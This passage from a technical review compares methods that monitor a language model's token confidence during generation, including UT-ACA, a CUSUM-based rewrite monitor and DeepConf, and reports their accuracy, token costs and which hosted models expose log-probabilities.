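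| Monitor's input | LSTM | Accuracy on tokens | Accuracy of the final summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | No | 26.8% | Not tested |
| Logit gap | Yes | 53.7% | Not tested |
| Embedding | No | 79.0% | 69.6% |
| Embedding | Yes | 80.1% | 68.6% |
| Both | No | 80.2% | 69.4% |
| Both | Yes | 83.4% | 70.5% |

Most of the token accuracy comes from the embedding. Adding the logit gap to the embedding and LSTM improves accuracy by 3.4 points, and adding the LSTM to the embedding and logit gap improves it by 3.2, but the final summaries hardly differ.

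The LSTM helps far more, adding 27 points, when the monitor has only the logit gap. The history of confidence may be informative, but the biographies also state each fact in a fixed form, with the attribute first, then the name, then the value. If the model's summaries follow the same form, the LSTM could learn where in the sentence errors usually occur. Zhou and colleagues didn't test shuffled tokens.

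The next table compares UT-ACA with InfLLM, which retrieves a fixed number of blocks for every token. The times include the whole process, from reading the document onward.

| System | Average tokens consulted | Summary accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfLLM, 8 blocks | 128 | 25.8% | 95.8 s |
| UT-ACA, up to 32 blocks | 123 | 45.2% | 98.4 s |
| InfLLM, 16 blocks | 256 | 51.2% | 97.5 s |
| UT-ACA, up to 48 blocks | 218 | 62.2% | 99.6 s |
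| InfLLM, 32 blocks | 512 | 72.3% | 99.6 s |
| UT-ACA, up to 96 blocks | 498 | 74.6% | 103.0 s |

For a similar amount of consulted text, UT-ACA is more accurate by 19 points at the smallest setting and by 2 points at the largest. It takes slightly longer because the model generates some tokens twice.

The monitor may not account for all of the higher accuracy. UT-ACA starts each answer with the maximum number of blocks and reduces it by 16 after each accepted token, so the amount of text varies even without an alarm. A version that expanded the context equally often but at random tokens would show how much the timing matters.

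UT-ACA can also tolerate frequent false alarms because each one does little harm, only making the model redo a token with more of the document available. The monitor flags about 19% of correct tokens. If its errors were independent, a sequence of 20 correct tokens would have a 98% chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

The monitor also ran without retraining on three other long-document benchmarks, with mixed results. On questions about stories, UT-ACA scored 16.9 using 109 consulted tokens, while InfLLM scored 15.6 using 256. On one set of shorter documents, UT-ACA scored 14.4 using 108 tokens, while InfLLM scored 14.9 using 128.

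### The CUSUM monitor's running total

In the monitor by Ettifouri and colleagues, an alarm makes the model rewrite a passage, so false alarms can do more damage. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only after evidence has built up over several windows. It uses CUSUM, a long-established method that detects changes in a series by keeping a running total.

A new 64-token window starts every 32 tokens. The window's score is a weighted sum of six features: average entropy, average negative log-probability, repeated phrases, rising confidence on repeated phrases, and local rises and falls in entropy. The first two largely duplicate each other because of the zero-mean identity. Comparing the score with reference windows from the same part of other answers gives the tail probability $q$, which the monitor converts into a factor:

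$$e=\tfrac14\left(0.1\,q^{-0.9}+0.3\,q^{-0.7}+0.5\,q^{-0.5}+0.7\,q^{-0.3}\right).$$

The monitor adds the logarithm of this factor to the running total. If the total is negative, the monitor resets it to zero before adding the next value.

| Tail probability | Factor | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | −0.58 |
| 0.05 | 1.97 | +0.68 |
| 0.01 | 5.41 | +1.69 |

An ordinary window lowers the total and an unusual one raises it. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the alarm threshold was 11.43. A total that starts at zero reaches this threshold after seven successive windows that each have a tail probability of 0.01, which together cover 256 tokens.

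CUSUM-type methods can offer mathematical guarantees about false alarms, but only under conditions that Ettifouri and colleagues could not establish for overlapping windows. They set the threshold from whole answers instead. Three of 62 correct, complete development answers (4.8%) raised an alarm, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%.

After an alarm, the software goes back to 64 tokens before the last point where the total reset to zero. It deletes the text after that position and restores the stored states of the language model and the monitor. The model then continues with a temperature of 0.6, a repetition penalty and a ban on the suspect phrases. The software can do this up to three times per answer.

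### Corrections, regressions and token cost

Ettifouri and colleagues tested the system on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, which they had compressed to four bits per weight. The model answered all 500 problems three times under each method. The random control also rewrites passages, but at random points and with a frequency set from development data.

| Result for 1,500 answers | No monitor | CUSUM monitor | Random rewriting |
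|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 821 (54.7%) | 846 (56.4%) | 819 (54.6%) |
| Share with rewriting | 0% | 22.6% | 9.4% |
| Tokens generated per answer | 4,367 | 4,591 | 4,361 |
| Answers that hit the length limit | 2 | 18 | 4 |

Rewriting after an alarm corrected 53 wrong answers and made 28 right ones wrong. The other 258 rewrites didn't change whether the answer was right. Overall, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 2.8. The random control suggests that rewriting by itself doesn't produce this gain, but the control intervened less than half as often as the monitor, so the comparison isn't exact.

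With the monitor, the model generated 5.1% more tokens, counting deleted ones, or about 13,500 extra tokens for each additional right answer. In one of the three runs, the researchers also tried majority voting over five answers. Voting was far more accurate, at 70.0%, but used about 118,000 extra tokens per additional right answer. The monitor used about 19,000 in that run, though it gained only five right answers.

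Tests in the same run don't show that the monitor needs its more elaborate parts. The model gave 281 correct answers with the full monitor and 280 with one that tracked only repetition, which raised 35 alarms instead of 107. Removing the reset to zero also gave 281, and always going back 1,024 tokens gave 284. Changing how the model continues seems to matter, since deleting text without those changes gave 270, fewer than the 276 without any monitor.

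The gain disappeared on Omni-MATH, a harder set of problems. With the monitor, the model generated 2.1% more tokens and its accuracy was 16.6%, compared with 16.7% without it. The monitor raised an alarm on only 4.6% of answers. Rewriting corrected two answers and made three correct ones wrong.

Ettifouri and colleagues suggest that errors on Omni-MATH may come from a lack of ability rather than from the loops and drift that the monitor targets. The new threshold, 47.7, may also keep the monitor from catching errors. They set it so that 14 of 299 answers from a 300-problem development set raised an alarm. The model solves about a sixth of such problems, so most of those answers were probably wrong, and a threshold that lets 95% of them pass can't catch many errors.

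### DeepConf's simple stopping rule

DeepConf, the method introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), stops generating weak answers early without training a monitor. It reduces the computation needed for majority voting when a model writes hundreds of reasoning traces for the same question. For each token, DeepConf computes the same kind of confidence value that NeuralConf receives. It averages these values over the latest 2,048 tokens and stops the trace if the average falls below a threshold.

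To set the threshold for each question, DeepConf has the model write 16 complete traces and records the lowest windowed average in each. The strict version sets the threshold so that about 10% of these traces stay above it, and the lenient version so that about 90% do. DeepConf weights each vote by the trace's confidence and stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote or the number of traces reaches a limit.

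In one test, traces averaged about 23,000 tokens, which allows about 20,000 checks per trace. Checking this often doesn't inflate the stopping rate, because the threshold is based on the lowest value in a whole trace.

The table compares the strict version with ordinary voting over 512 traces on several mathematics contests.

| Language model | Contest | Ordinary voting | DeepConf, strict | Tokens saved |
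|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 78% |
| DeepSeek 8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3 32B | BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |

Accuracy rose in eight of the 12 combinations of model and contest, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The differences involve few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 5.8-point gain there amounts to fewer than two.

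Part of the token saving comes from ending the vote early, which ordinary voting in this comparison never does. The lenient version should stop only about a tenth of new traces, yet it saved 59% of the tokens for DeepSeek on AIME 2024, so most of that saving must come from questions where the traces soon agreed.

DeepConf compares traces only with others for the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain its gains. But when a model is confidently wrong, favouring confident traces strengthens the wrong answer. Fu and colleagues say this is why strict filtering sometimes lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy. DeepConf also needs 16 complete traces before it can stop any trace early, so it can't monitor a single answer.

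None of these papers compares a trained sequence monitor with DeepConf's rule during generation. Such a comparison would show whether learning from the order of the probabilities improves on a moving average.

### Which services return log-probabilities

In late 2026, the strongest hosted models often don't provide the token probabilities that these monitors need. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove log-probability settings from a request unless the model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none" as a reasoning effort.

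| Model or service | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | Field always empty |
| Gemini, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | Not supported, according to an undated forum reply |

The entry for Claude comes from Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of a guide to using Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, warns that the interface ignores most unsupported fields without returning an error. The entry for Gemini comes from a reply to Jiri_Podivin in the thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* on Google's developer forum. The reply doesn't cover Gemini's own interface, and Thoria and colleagues did obtain the top 20 log-probabilities from Gemini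 2.5 Pro.

The studies of live monitors used much smaller or older models than these. Zhou and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, Ettifouri and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Fu and colleagues used open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. HALT's largest model was Llama 3.1 70B.

Some of these systems need more from a hosted model than token probabilities. UT-ACA needs the model's internal activations and control over which text the model consults, and the CUSUM system has to restore the model to an earlier state. This access is available to a company running its own model and to anyone running an open-weight one. DeepConf only has to stop a reasoning trace, but it needs log-probabilities for the reasoning tokens, which the GPT-6 models don't return.

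Users of a closed model could instead score its visible answer with an open model, as HALT does on HUB, but the monitor would have no access to reasoning that the service hides.
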